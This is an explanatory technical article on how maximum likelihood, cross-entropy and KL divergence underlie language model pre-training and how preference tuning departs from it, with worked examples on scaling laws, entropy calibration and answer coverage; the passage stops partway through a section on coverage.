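# Maximum likelihood in language model training, and how preference tuning departs from it

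## Likelihood, cross-entropy and the stages of training

Maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) is a general method for fitting a statistical model to data by choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Most of the training of large language models, the systems that run ChatGPT and similar assistants, uses this method. A developer collects trillions of words of existing text and adjusts a neural network to give that text as high a probability as possible. The resulting model predicts text well but does not yet behave like an assistant, so more rounds of training follow. Some of these rounds keep the maximum likelihood objective and change only the data. Others, called preference tuning, train on judgments of which of two answers is better and change the objective as well.

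### A distribution over texts

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. A model that predicts one token at a time therefore defines a probability distribution over complete texts.

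*Lecture 4 Post-Training and Safety Alignment* (Wang, 2025), from a university course on generative AI safety, treats this joint distribution as the real object of interest and next-token prediction as just the most popular way to get it. Anyone who has the joint distribution can use Bayes' rule to work out a missing word in the middle of a sentence, even though the model learned only from left to right. Training a model to fill in blanks, as was done with some older models, works less well as a way to get the joint distribution, and Wang points out that it does not amount to MLE for a distribution over texts.

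A language model with fixed parameters gives each text x a probability q(x), and these probabilities sum to one over all texts. The same number is called the likelihood of the parameters when the text is fixed and the parameters vary, and likelihoods need not sum to one across parameter values. For N texts treated as independent draws, the likelihood is the product q(x₁) × q(x₂) × … × q(x_N). This product is usually extremely small, so in practice people work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the individual probabilities. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the same parameters maximize both the likelihood and the log-likelihood.

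### A question about chewing gum

Suppose the prompt "What happens if you swallow chewing gum?" occurs ten times in the training data. Six times it is followed by a myth (the gum stays in your stomach for seven years), three times by the correct answer (it passes through you like other things you can't digest), and once by another quiz question, because the page was a list of trivia. If we treat each continuation as a single fixed string, the data distribution p assigns them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose also that a half-trained model q assigns them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

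The likelihood of the ten continuations under this model is 0.5⁶ × 0.3³ × 0.2, or about 0.000084. A model that matched the proportions in the data would give 0.6⁶ × 0.3³ × 0.1, or about 0.000126, the highest likelihood possible with any three probabilities. Maximum likelihood therefore makes a flexible enough model reproduce the frequencies in the data. The average natural log-likelihood per continuation is −0.938 for the first model and −0.898 for the second.

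The negatives of these two numbers are the entropy of the data and the cross-entropy. The entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), is the average surprise that remains for a forecaster who knows p exactly. Here it is about 0.898 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or about 1.30 bits. The cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x), is the average surprise for a forecaster who uses q while the data follow p. Here it is about 0.938 nats. The difference, about 0.040 nats, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)], which is the log-ratio of the two probabilities averaged under the first distribution, p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree.

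The link between these quantities and MLE takes three lines. Let p(x) be the share of the N training texts that are identical to x. Then:

average log-likelihood = (1/N) Σᵢ log q(xᵢ) = Σₓ p(x) log q(x)

Σₓ p(x) log q(x) = −H(p, q)

−H(p, q) = −H(p) − KL(p‖q)

The entropy H(p) depends only on the data, not on the model's parameters, so maximising the average log-likelihood minimises both the cross-entropy and KL(p‖q). Engineers who minimise a cross-entropy loss are therefore doing what statisticians call maximising a likelihood.

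Nobody knows the entropy of real text, so researchers can't tell how much of a reported loss is that entropy, which is the lowest loss any model could achieve, and how much is the model's error. Most long texts in a real corpus also occur exactly once, which makes the exact training proportions a poor target. Developers instead want low cross-entropy on text that the model has not trained on, and they estimate it with a held-out test set.

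### Two directions of KL, and calibration

KL divergence is not symmetric. The derivation uses forward KL, KL(p‖q), which averages over samples from the target. Reverse KL, KL(q‖p), averages over samples from the model. For the half-trained model the two are close, with forward KL about 0.040 and reverse KL about 0.047.

Forward and reverse KL differ sharply when a model has nearly settled on one answer. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98 and the other two continuations 0.01 each, forward KL rises to about 2.33, while reverse KL is about 1.10. If the correct answer's probability reaches 1, forward KL becomes infinite, because the data contain texts that the model now rules out, but reverse KL rises only to about 1.20. Reverse KL adds no penalty for a continuation that the model never produces, and its heavy penalties fall on outputs that are rare or absent in the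 target. A model with limited capacity therefore tends to spread its probability widely under forward KL, whereas under reverse KL it can drop whole categories of text with only a modest penalty. Current training recipes use both directions, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion about what preference tuning does.

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model states or assigns match how often it is right. A forecaster who says "30%" on a hundred occasions is calibrated if the event happens on about thirty of them. The half-trained model is slightly miscalibrated because it gives the quiz question a probability of 0.2 when the true rate is 0.1. The model that copies the data is perfectly calibrated as a forecaster of text, but it is badly calibrated if its 0.6 is read as confidence that gum really does stay in the stomach for seven years. A calibration result therefore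 means little unless the reader knows whether the researchers counted "right" as predicting the text or as stating the truth.

### Where the ideas come from

Most of these ideas are much older than the systems that now use them. The statistician Ronald Fisher named likelihood and set out the method of maximum likelihood in the early 1920s. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined entropy in 1948. In 1951 he estimated the entropy of printed English by having people guess a text letter by letter, which is close to what a language model's training loss measures today. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced their divergence the same year. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next word by maximising log-likelihood. The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current models, followed in 2017, and OpenAI's first GPT in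 2018. Networks and datasets grew enormously over this period, but the training objective stayed the same. Preference tuning is more recent, and Lambert, in *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, dates its first use on language models to 2019 and credits InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, with the recipe that became standard.

### What goes into each stage

Language models are typically trained in four stages: pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes all four in unusual detail for two open models from a group of Swiss institutions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

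Pre-training uses raw text, including web pages, code, mathematics and legal documents. The first Apertus models trained on 15 trillion tokens, and version 1.5 adds roughly 4 trillion for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger, including tokens converted from images and audio. Training maximises the log-probability of each next token given the ones before it, but only over a chosen part of the data, so it does not match MLE exactly. Xu and colleagues leave a random subset of positions out of the loss so that the model does not memorise passages word for word, and after the first phase they also exclude image and audio tokens as targets.

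The result is a base model, which continues text. Lambert gives the example of a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it supplied the right name, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

Some recent base models have also learned from another model's probabilities. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two base models that started from earlier base models and went through a trillion tokens of distillation, in which a small model learns to match the output probabilities of a larger one. The loss for Lightning, the smaller of the two, combined forward KL from the teacher with ordinary cross-entropy on the text, weighted nine to one. For Super, NVIDIA used a variant of reverse KL. A base model has therefore not necessarily been trained purely by maximum likelihood on found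 text, though that still describes most of the training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. The text part of the Apertus SFT set holds about 3.7 million examples, and other language models wrote many of the answers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that SFT uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, but on better-chosen examples. Developers usually restrict which tokens count toward that loss. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) masks the user's words, the system instructions and the output of tools, so the loss covers only the assistant's own tokens. With this masking, SFT is maximum likelihood estimation of answers given prompts.

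Preference tuning takes in preference data, records of which of two answers to the same prompt a person or another model judged better. The classic version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it has two steps. First the developer fits a reward model, a network that gives an answer a single score r. The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which says that answer A beats answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This step is itself MLE, only of judgments rather than text. Then the developer trains the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy and the symbol π, to maximise

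expected reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

on answers that the policy itself generates. Here π_ref is the reference model, a fixed copy of the model that tuning started from, and β sets the price of moving away from it. The penalty is a reverse KL with the reference model as its target, and the optimum is the reference distribution reweighted in favour of high-reward answers. No text from a dataset appears in this formula as something to imitate. It is at this point that the objective stops being the likelihood of text.

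Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the preference data, without a separate reward model. Xu and colleagues used DPO and tuned the smaller model online, on samples it generated during training. The model wrote twelve answers to each prompt, a judge model scored them for helpfulness, and the best and worst answers became the preference pair. On the larger model, online tuning alone led to short and brittle answers, so they added a round of offline tuning, on a fixed dataset, before it.

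The remaining stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, uses prompts that come with a test. In the Apertus mixture of about 349,000 prompts, a program compares mathematical answers with the known result, runs code against test cases, and checks whether a reply obeyed formal constraints such as a required format. Training maximises the expected reward from those checks, so any answer that passes is rewarded, whether or not a person would have written it.

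### The order varies

Xu and colleagues ran the checkable tasks before DPO, reversing the textbook order, and gave the smaller model a short final stage that steers it towards a published charter of principles, again with a reverse KL as the loss. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) kept the textbook order for the main models in *Olmo 3*, a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what changes inside models after pre-training, lists the released checkpoints of both families alongside those of the older OLMo 2. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) adds a stage of on-policy distillation, in which the model writes an answer and a teacher supplies target probabilities at every token.

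| Model | Stages after pre-training, in order |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | SFT; DPO; reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
| Olmo 3 Think and Instruct | SFT; DPO; reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | reinforcement learning on checkable tasks only |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | SFT; reinforcement learning on checkable tasks; online DPO; charter stage |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | SFT; reinforcement learning on checkable tasks; offline DPO; online DPO |
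| Muse Glimmer 30B | SFT; on-policy distillation; reinforcement learning on reward models and checkers together |
| Rufus-Air | SFT; three stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, code and instructions; three stages of tool use; RLHF |

A before-and-after comparison of "preference tuning" can therefore mean different things in different models. In Rufus-Air, RLHF comes last, after seven other stages have reshaped the model, and handles the open-ended quality that no hard checker can test. In Olmo 3, DPO comes straight after SFT and is partly meant to prepare the model for the reinforcement learning that follows.

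Pre-training still takes most of the time. Ettinger and colleagues report that training their 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days, including about 47 for the likelihood stages before SFT. The RL-Zero row shows that a developer can train a base model directly on rewards, without demonstrations. But Ettinger and colleagues built that variant mainly to study how pre-training data affect reinforcement learning, and Lambert still regards SFT as a necessary foundation for the best performance.

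## How pre-training maximises the likelihood of text

Pre-training repeats one short calculation many times. The network predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text, the program computes the loss, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it.

### One training step

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes how a corpus becomes training examples. The developer joins the documents into one long stream of tokens and cuts it into blocks of fixed length, say 4,096 tokens. Long articles span several blocks, and short ones share a block. Each block counts as one text x in the likelihood formula. Neighbouring blocks often come from the same article, so the usual assumption that the texts are independent draws is only roughly true.

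For a block of T tokens, the chain rule of probability gives

q(x) = q(x₁) × q(x₂ | x₁) × … × q(x_T | x₁ … x_T₋₁)

and taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log q(x) = Σₜ −log q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Each term is the loss for one token, and minimising the sum over all blocks is maximum likelihood estimation for the corpus.

To compute one term, the network condenses the prefix (the tokens so far) into a vector h of a few thousand numbers. Every token v in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length, and its inner product with h is the token's score z_v, also called its logit. Scores can be any real numbers, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, giving q_v = exp(z_v) / Σₖ exp(z_k).

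Suppose a model has a vocabulary of just three tokens, "years", "days" and "hours", and gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the prefix "Swallowed gum stays in your body for several". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the training text continues with "days", the loss is −log 0.245, or about 1.41 nats.

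The optimiser also needs the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each score changes. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) contains a short derivation. With y as the token that actually came next:

loss = −log q_y = −z_y + log Σₖ exp(z_k)

∂loss/∂z_v = q_v − 1 if v is the observed token y, and q_v otherwise

Training moves each score against its gradient. A step of size 1, applied directly to the three scores, would have this effect:

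| Next token | Score | Probability | Gradient | New score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| years | 2 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 1.335 | 0.362 |
| days (observed) | 1 | 0.245 | −0.755 | 1.755 | 0.551 |
| hours | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | −0.090 | 0.087 |

The loss falls from 1.41 to 0.60. If the model had already given "days" a probability of 0.99, its score would have risen by only 0.01, so tokens that the model predicts well contribute almost nothing to learning.

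In a real network, the optimiser changes the scores only indirectly, by adjusting the parameters. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards through the network to convert the gradient for the scores into a gradient for every parameter. Prefixes with similar continuations have similar vectors h, so correcting the prediction after one prefix also changes the predictions after similar prefixes, including ones that never occurred in the corpus.

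Computing the exact gradient would take a full pass through the corpus for every adjustment to the parameters. Developers instead estimate it from a small random batch, which is noisy but right on average. Most use AdamW, an optimiser that scales the step separately for each parameter. This procedure is not guaranteed to reach the highest possible likelihood, and Aboulalaâ points out that quite different parameter values can define the same distribution.

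*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) rewrites the cross-entropy gradient as if it came from reinforcement learning. The implied reward is positive for the observed token and zero for every other token, including "years" and "hours". These other tokens are not marked as wrong, and they lose probability only because the total must remain one. If the next document with this prefix repeats the myth about gum, the same calculation brings the probability of "days" back down.

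Over many documents these pushes partly cancel. The average gradient for each score is the predicted probability minus the observed frequency. If "years" follows the prefix six times in ten, "days" three times and "hours" once, the average gradients at the original scores are 0.065, −0.055 and −0.010. They reach zero when the model's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

### Why log loss favours the true probabilities

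A loss is proper if stating the true probabilities minimises a forecaster's expected loss, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Log loss is strictly proper because its expected value is the cross-entropy, which is lowest only when the forecast q equals the true distribution p.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, illustrates this with an event whose true probability is 0.7. A forecaster who says 0.7 has an expected log loss of 0.61 nats. The loss rises to 0.69 for a forecast of 0.5, 0.76 for 0.9, and 1.39 for 0.99. Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, is not proper, because forecasters who say 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all predict "yes" and are all right 70% of the time.

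Like log loss, the Brier score is strictly proper. It squares the difference between forecast and outcome, and *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) sets out how to train a language model on it. But log loss depends only on the probability of the token that occurred. According to Aboulalaâ, it is the only strictly proper score with this property, apart from rescaled versions of itself, which lets the loss of a text split into the losses of its tokens. The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast never exceeds 1, whereas log loss has no upper limit, so training on log loss keeps some probability on almost everything.

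The guarantee assumes that the model can represent the true distribution, which no real network can do exactly. At best, a network reaches the distribution closest to p in forward KL among those its parameters allow. The true distribution describes how often people write something, so text with high probability is, in Aboulalaâ's phrase, "typical, not correct".

### Loss as code length

Log loss also measures how far a model can compress a text. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, assigns every possible text its own interval between 0 and 1, as wide as the model's probability for that text. It stores the text as a binary fraction inside that interval, and wider intervals need fewer digits. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) explain in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that the code for a text x takes at most −log₂ q(x) + 2 bits. The two extra bits are for the whole text,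 however long it is. In the gum example, "days" accounts for about 2.03 bits before the training step and 0.86 bits after it.

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) used code length to compare 80 base models on 7,000 text samples, collected in July 2026 to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. Gemma-4-31B had the best overall result. It would compress the texts to 6.00% of their original size, averaged over 14 categories, with English fiction at 9.17% and C++ code at 3.16%. These figures exclude the model itself, which takes up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) notes that a complete description of the data has to include both the model and the compressed data.

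Conversely, Mazor and colleagues prove that a good compressor yields an equally good next-token predictor if it is monotone, meaning that its codewords sort in the same order as the texts they stand for. This condition is essential if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, because some perfect compressors would then yield no efficient predictor. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist. Mazor and colleagues think this explains why earlier language models built from general compressors predicted rather poorly.

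When the training loss is read as code length, every bit counts equally, so saving a bit on a website's menu text lowers the loss exactly as much as saving a bit on a statement about how long swallowed gum stays in the body.

### Training on true prefixes

During training, the prefix always comes from the corpus. Even if the model gives "years" most of its probability, the next prediction starts from "days", because that is what the text contains. This practice, called teacher forcing, follows from the chain rule, in which every factor conditions on the actual earlier tokens. It is also efficient, because the network processes all the positions in a block at once. In the code printed in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), the targets are the input tokens shifted by one place.

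During training, the model predicts each token from a prefix of existing text, but when it generates text, the prefix includes its own earlier output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes how one error can produce a prefix unlike those in training, which makes further errors more likely.

Aboulalaâ gives a rough calculation of the risk, assuming that the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.97⁵⁰⁰, or about one in four million. This surely overstates the danger, because it treats any such token as derailing the text, and a model can often carry on well after an odd adjective. But implausible tokens do receive some probability, because forward KL leads a model to spread its probability widely.

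It is less settled how much the mismatch matters in practice. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) reports that exposure bias considerably reduces quality in audio, but cites experimental evidence that the effect on text models may be small. A fair test has to separate error caused by drift from ordinary prediction error. *DistillLens* (2026), which concerns small models trained to imitate larger ones, does this with a measure adapted from Arora and colleagues (2022). The measure is the small model's total divergence from its teacher on prefixes the small model wrote, minus the total expected if the teacher had written the prefixes. The difference is the error due to drift alone.

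A model that matched p exactly would not drift, because its own prefixes would follow the same distribution as human ones. Drift occurs because the trained model still has some error and the loss never covers prefixes that the model generated.

### Entropy calibration

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) gives the fullest measurements of this drift. It compares two averages of −log q: the model's entropy, which is the average over texts the model writes, and its log loss, which is the average over texts people write. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal. A perfect model would be calibrated, because both averages would equal the entropy of human text. An imperfect model can also be calibrated, because the averages can agree even when the model spreads its probability over the wrong texts. The output tends towards incoherence when the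 model's entropy is too high, and towards repetition when it is too low.

Braverman and colleagues proved in 2020 that if a model's KL divergence from the true distribution is ε, its entropy at step t can differ from its log loss by as much as ε + √(εt). This bound grows with t, so even a tiny error per token allows a large gap late in a long text.

Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems, starting from 128 tokens of human text. Log loss on the human texts stayed flat or fell slightly from one position to the next, while entropy on the models' own texts kept rising as they generated more.

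Calibration error on prose fell very little as models grew. The exponent relating error to model size was around zero for the older families, Llama 2 and Pythia, and around −0.13 for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. With an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error tenfold would take a model ten billion times as large. The error fell faster on programming solutions, with exponents of about −0.2 and −0.35.

Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to rare tokens. In their simplified setting, the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, and a generation goes wrong once it includes a token that appeared only once in training. After training on m tokens, the chance of producing such a token at each step scales as m^(1/α − 1). For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and the chance barely changes with more data, because the added text repeats tokens that were rare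 but also introduces new rare ones. For the programming data, α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. The measured values are fairly close to these predictions, but they come from only three datasets, and Cao and colleagues call for more.

Users of chat assistants seldom see this kind of breakdown because developers suppress it. One method is to divide the scores by a temperature below 1 before the softmax, which shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. In the experiments, lowering the temperature to between 0.95 and 0.8 reduced entropy but raised the log loss on human text, so the model covered less of what people write. Instruction-tuned versions also had lower entropy and higher log loss, and the largest had too little entropy.

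Cao and colleagues also prove that this trade-off is avoidable in principle. Their procedure adjusts each candidate token according to how much entropy its continuations would have, which calibrates the model without raising log loss. It assumes that accurate predictors of that future entropy can be trained, and it needs a separate one for every step and every candidate token. They consider it impractical to implement.

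### What practice adds to maximum likelihood

A large enough network could lower its training loss by memorising the corpus. If it matched the corpus's exact frequencies, it would assign a probability of zero to every new text. Developers therefore monitor the generalisation gap, which is the loss on new text minus the loss on training text.

A change can improve a model and also widen the gap between its training loss and its loss on new text. In *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026) trained models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories, with prefixes of different lengths. Longer prefixes reduced both losses over a substantial range, but typically reduced the training loss more. Training loss is therefore a poor guide to how much a change helps on new text.

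Regularisation limits how closely a model fits its training data. Weight decay, which AdamW applies at each step, shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero, so only patterns that recur in the data keep large weights. This is close to adding a prior that favours small parameters, and the result is no longer pure MLE. Leaving random positions out of the loss, as the Apertus team did, serves a similar purpose. Early stopping ends training when the loss on held-out text stops improving. Large runs more often end at a preset token budget, which also leaves the likelihood below its maximum.

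### The corpus as a choice of target

Data selection changes the target more than any of these methods does. If a developer draws text from several sources with weights wᵢ, training minimises forward KL from the mixture Σ wᵢpᵢ, whatever the natural proportions of those sources on the web. Suppose a quality filter removes five of the six pages that repeat the myth about swallowed gum. The proportions become 0.2 for the myth, 0.6 for the correct answer and 0.2 for the quiz question, and the best-fitting model now favours the correct answer, even though the loss function is the same.

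Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured this effect by training models from scratch on four public corpora with the same recipe. For each corpus and benchmark, they computed the cross-entropy −Σ Q(w) log P(w), where Q is the benchmark's distribution of single words and P is the corpus's. A low value means that the corpus uses the benchmark's vocabulary in similar proportions. For models of 3.36 billion parameters, ranking three of the corpora by this value matched their ranking by accuracy on all eight benchmarks in the main comparison. FineWeb-Edu, which consists of educational web pages, led on science questions, while C4, an older web collection, led on two tests of everyday situations.

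These corpora differ in many ways besides word frequencies, so Kim and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They ranked the documents within a single corpus by how well they matched the vocabulary of seven target benchmarks, kept the best-matching 20% to 80%, and trained each model on 70 billion tokens. On DCLM, another web corpus, accuracy on the targets rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit that selection cut from the cross-entropy. Four benchmarks outside the target set showed no such trend. On FineWeb-Edu, keeping the best-matching 20% raised target accuracy from 59.1% to 61.9% at the smaller of two model sizes. Accuracy on the other benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 43.4%, which is less than the variation between training runs.

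The selection used the benchmarks' own words, so Kim and colleagues treat the gains as an upper bound. Copied test questions don't explain most of the gains, since removing overlapping documents still left 3.40 points of a 4.13-point gain on DCLM. But the measure covers only word frequencies, and it failed to rank corpora on grammar, arithmetic or non-English tests. Most of the benchmarks were also multiple-choice and counted the option with the highest likelihood as the model's answer. The experiment shows that data selection moves a base model's probabilities in a chosen direction, but not how much of that shift remains after later tuning.

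Data selection can also determine whether a model's confidence is related to its accuracy. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) tracked how models spread their probability over possible answers while working through a problem. In base models, the correct answer did not reliably become more probable as the model grew more certain. This link was generally stronger after supervised and reasoning-oriented training, and a controlled fine-tuning experiment showed it emerging during supervised training. Supervised training still maximises likelihood, but its examples pair reasoning with correct answers, which general web text does only some of the time.

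## What a low prediction loss guarantees

Statisticians have proved that the maximum likelihood estimate approaches the true parameter setting as the sample grows, provided that some setting reproduces the data distribution exactly and that different settings give different distributions. This property is called consistency. A language model meets neither condition. Different settings can give the same distribution, but this does little harm because users care about the probabilities, not the parameters. However, no setting exactly reproduces the distribution of human writing, and this changes what training converges to.

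### The closest model in the class

A model is misspecified if no choice of parameters matches the data distribution. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) traces the theory of this case to Peter Huber, who proved in 1967 that the maximum likelihood estimate still settles on a fixed limit. Five years later Hirotugu Akaike identified the limit as the parameters that minimise the KL divergence from the true distribution, and Halbert White extended the theory in the early 1980s. With unlimited data, then, the estimate approaches

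θ* = argmin KL(p‖q_θ)

which picks out the member of the class closest to p in forward KL.

Suppose quiz pages and medical pages are equally common, and the myth about gum follows the question on 60% of quiz pages and 10% of medical pages. A small model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of page does best by giving the myth a probability of 35% on both, however much text it trains on. That is too low for quiz pages and too high for medical ones. Its average loss on "myth or something else" is 0.647 nats, compared with 0.499 for a model that gives the correct probability for each kind of page. The difference of 0.148 nats is the KL divergence, and only a better model can reduce it.

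The small model is still calibrated, because the myth follows in 35% of the cases where it forecasts 35%. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) states more generally that when a model is calibrated, the KL part of its loss equals the information about the next token that the context contains but the prediction leaves out. Even a model that ignores the context and always gives each token its overall frequency is fully calibrated. Across 45 public checkpoints, recalibrating the probabilities lowered the loss on held-out text by less than 0.34%, so miscalibration accounts for very little of the loss.

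### Scaling laws and the entropy of text

The entropy of real text is unknown, but researchers can estimate it by extrapolation. They measure the loss of models of many sizes and fit a curve, usually of the form

L(M, D) = E + A/M^a + B/D^b

where M is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which stands for the entropy of the text. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) explains the second term as error from the model's limited capacity and the third as error from finite data and training steps.

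Early fits differed on whether to include E. Henighan and colleagues (2020) left it out, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) cites their exponent for model size as 0.07. With that exponent, ten times as many parameters cut the whole loss by about 15%. Hoffmann and colleagues included E in their 2022 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, and *Predict before you train* (2026) gives their exponents as 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. Under this fit, ten times as many parameters cut the size term by about 54% and leave E unchanged.

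The two size exponents look very different partly because they describe different quantities. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* tests this by fitting the curve to six Pythia models with and without a floor. Omitting the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the fit's mean squared error by almost a factor of ten.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted E + A/M^a to 77 public checkpoints, with no data term. They measured the losses on web text from August 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. The shared floor, E, was 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334, and the exponents ran from 0.191 for Pythia to 0.313 for a family called Delphi. The range for E is narrow, but it matters a lot for judging a good model, because a model with a loss of 0.40 nats per byte could have a remaining error anywhere from 0.07 to 0.14.

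The floor also depends on the kind of text and on how much context the model can use. In tests by Tan and colleagues, the best overall model compressed C++ code to about 0.18 nats per byte, already well below the floor for web text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) assumes that the entropy of the next token falls as a power law in the number of earlier tokens available, so a model that can use longer contexts has a lower floor.

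*Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) questions whether the floor is above zero. It compares the Chinchilla form with an alternative called Farseer, whose fitted floor is close to zero, and argues that nearly every long prefix in a corpus is unique, which leaves no uncertainty about what follows. But that holds only within the corpus. Another writer could have continued the same prefix differently, so the argument explains a low loss on training text better than a low loss on new text. A fitted floor near zero is also weak evidence that the true floor is zero. *Predict before you train* obtains one for a particle-physics task whose true floor is certainly positive, and does not treat the fitted value as the real limit.

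Researchers have also reported that the power law fails for the largest models, whose loss falls more slowly than the law predicts. A floor on the loss would cause this slowdown if the fitted law left it out. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) offers a different explanation. It splits the loss into three parts and finds, across 32 models, that only one part follows a power law and that this part makes up a smaller share of the loss as models grow.

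Some of the remaining error can be measured without knowing E. If two models disagree, at least one is wrong, and averaging their log-probabilities gives a forecast with a lower loss than the two have on average. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use this improvement to measure part of the KL divergence. That part shrank slowly with model size, with exponents of 0.118 to 0.200 in the public families, while their estimate of the error left after averaging shrank faster, with exponents of 0.240 to 0.326. The second estimate depends on E, and comparing models cannot reveal a mistake they all share.

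### From tokens to whole answers

A model with a low loss per token can still be far off in the probabilities it gives whole answers. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. That same average could come from a model that makes every answer about 22,000 times less likely than it should be, or from one that gives most answers the right probability and makes a few practically impossible.

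Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, introduce a measure that separates them. Let y be a complete answer to a prompt x. The coverage profile is

Cov_N(p‖q) = the probability, when y comes from p, that p(y|x)/q(y|x) ≥ N

The coverage profile is the share of answers from the data distribution that the model makes at least N times too unlikely, so lower values are better. KL divergence is the mean, over the same answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the data distribution's probability to the model's. The coverage profile describes the tail of that logarithm, because it is the probability that the logarithm is at least log N.

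In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N answers from a model and keeps the one that scores highest on some test. If the model makes an answer 1,000 times too unlikely, finding that answer takes roughly 1,000 times as many draws.

A simple argument connects the two measures. Write r for the ratio p(y|x)/q(y|x) and define

g(r) = log r − 1 + 1/r

This function is never negative, and it increases with r once r exceeds 1. Its average over answers from p is at most the KL divergence, because 1/r averages to at most 1. Every answer with r ≥ N contributes at least g(N) to that average, so

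KL(p‖q) ≥ Cov_N × (log N − 1 + 1/N)

and therefore, for N > e,

Cov_N ≤ KL(p‖q) / log(N/e)

The chewing-gum model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98 has a KL divergence of 2.33 nats. It underestimates the probability of the myth (60% of the data) by a factor of 60 and that of the quiz question (10%) by a factor of 10.

| N | Cov_N | Upper bound from KL |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 | 3.83 |
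| 20 | 0.6 | 1.17 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.65 |

Cov_N is a probability, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. The problem is much worse for long answers. Lowering the bound to a failure rate ε requires N to be roughly exp(KL/ε). With a KL divergence of 10 nats and a target of 0.1, N is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³ samples. Chen and colleagues show that the bound is nearly tight for some pairs of distributions, so any better guarantee has to come from something specific to maximum likelihood.

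### Infinite KL with good coverage

The simplest example is a Bernoulli model, which has two possible answers. If the rare answer has a true probability of 0.001 and the training set contains 100 examples, there is about a 90% chance that the rare answer never appears. If it doesn't appear, maximum likelihood gives it a probability of zero, and the KL divergence is infinite. But Cov_N is only 0.001 for every N above 1.002, because the model fails only on the rare answer.

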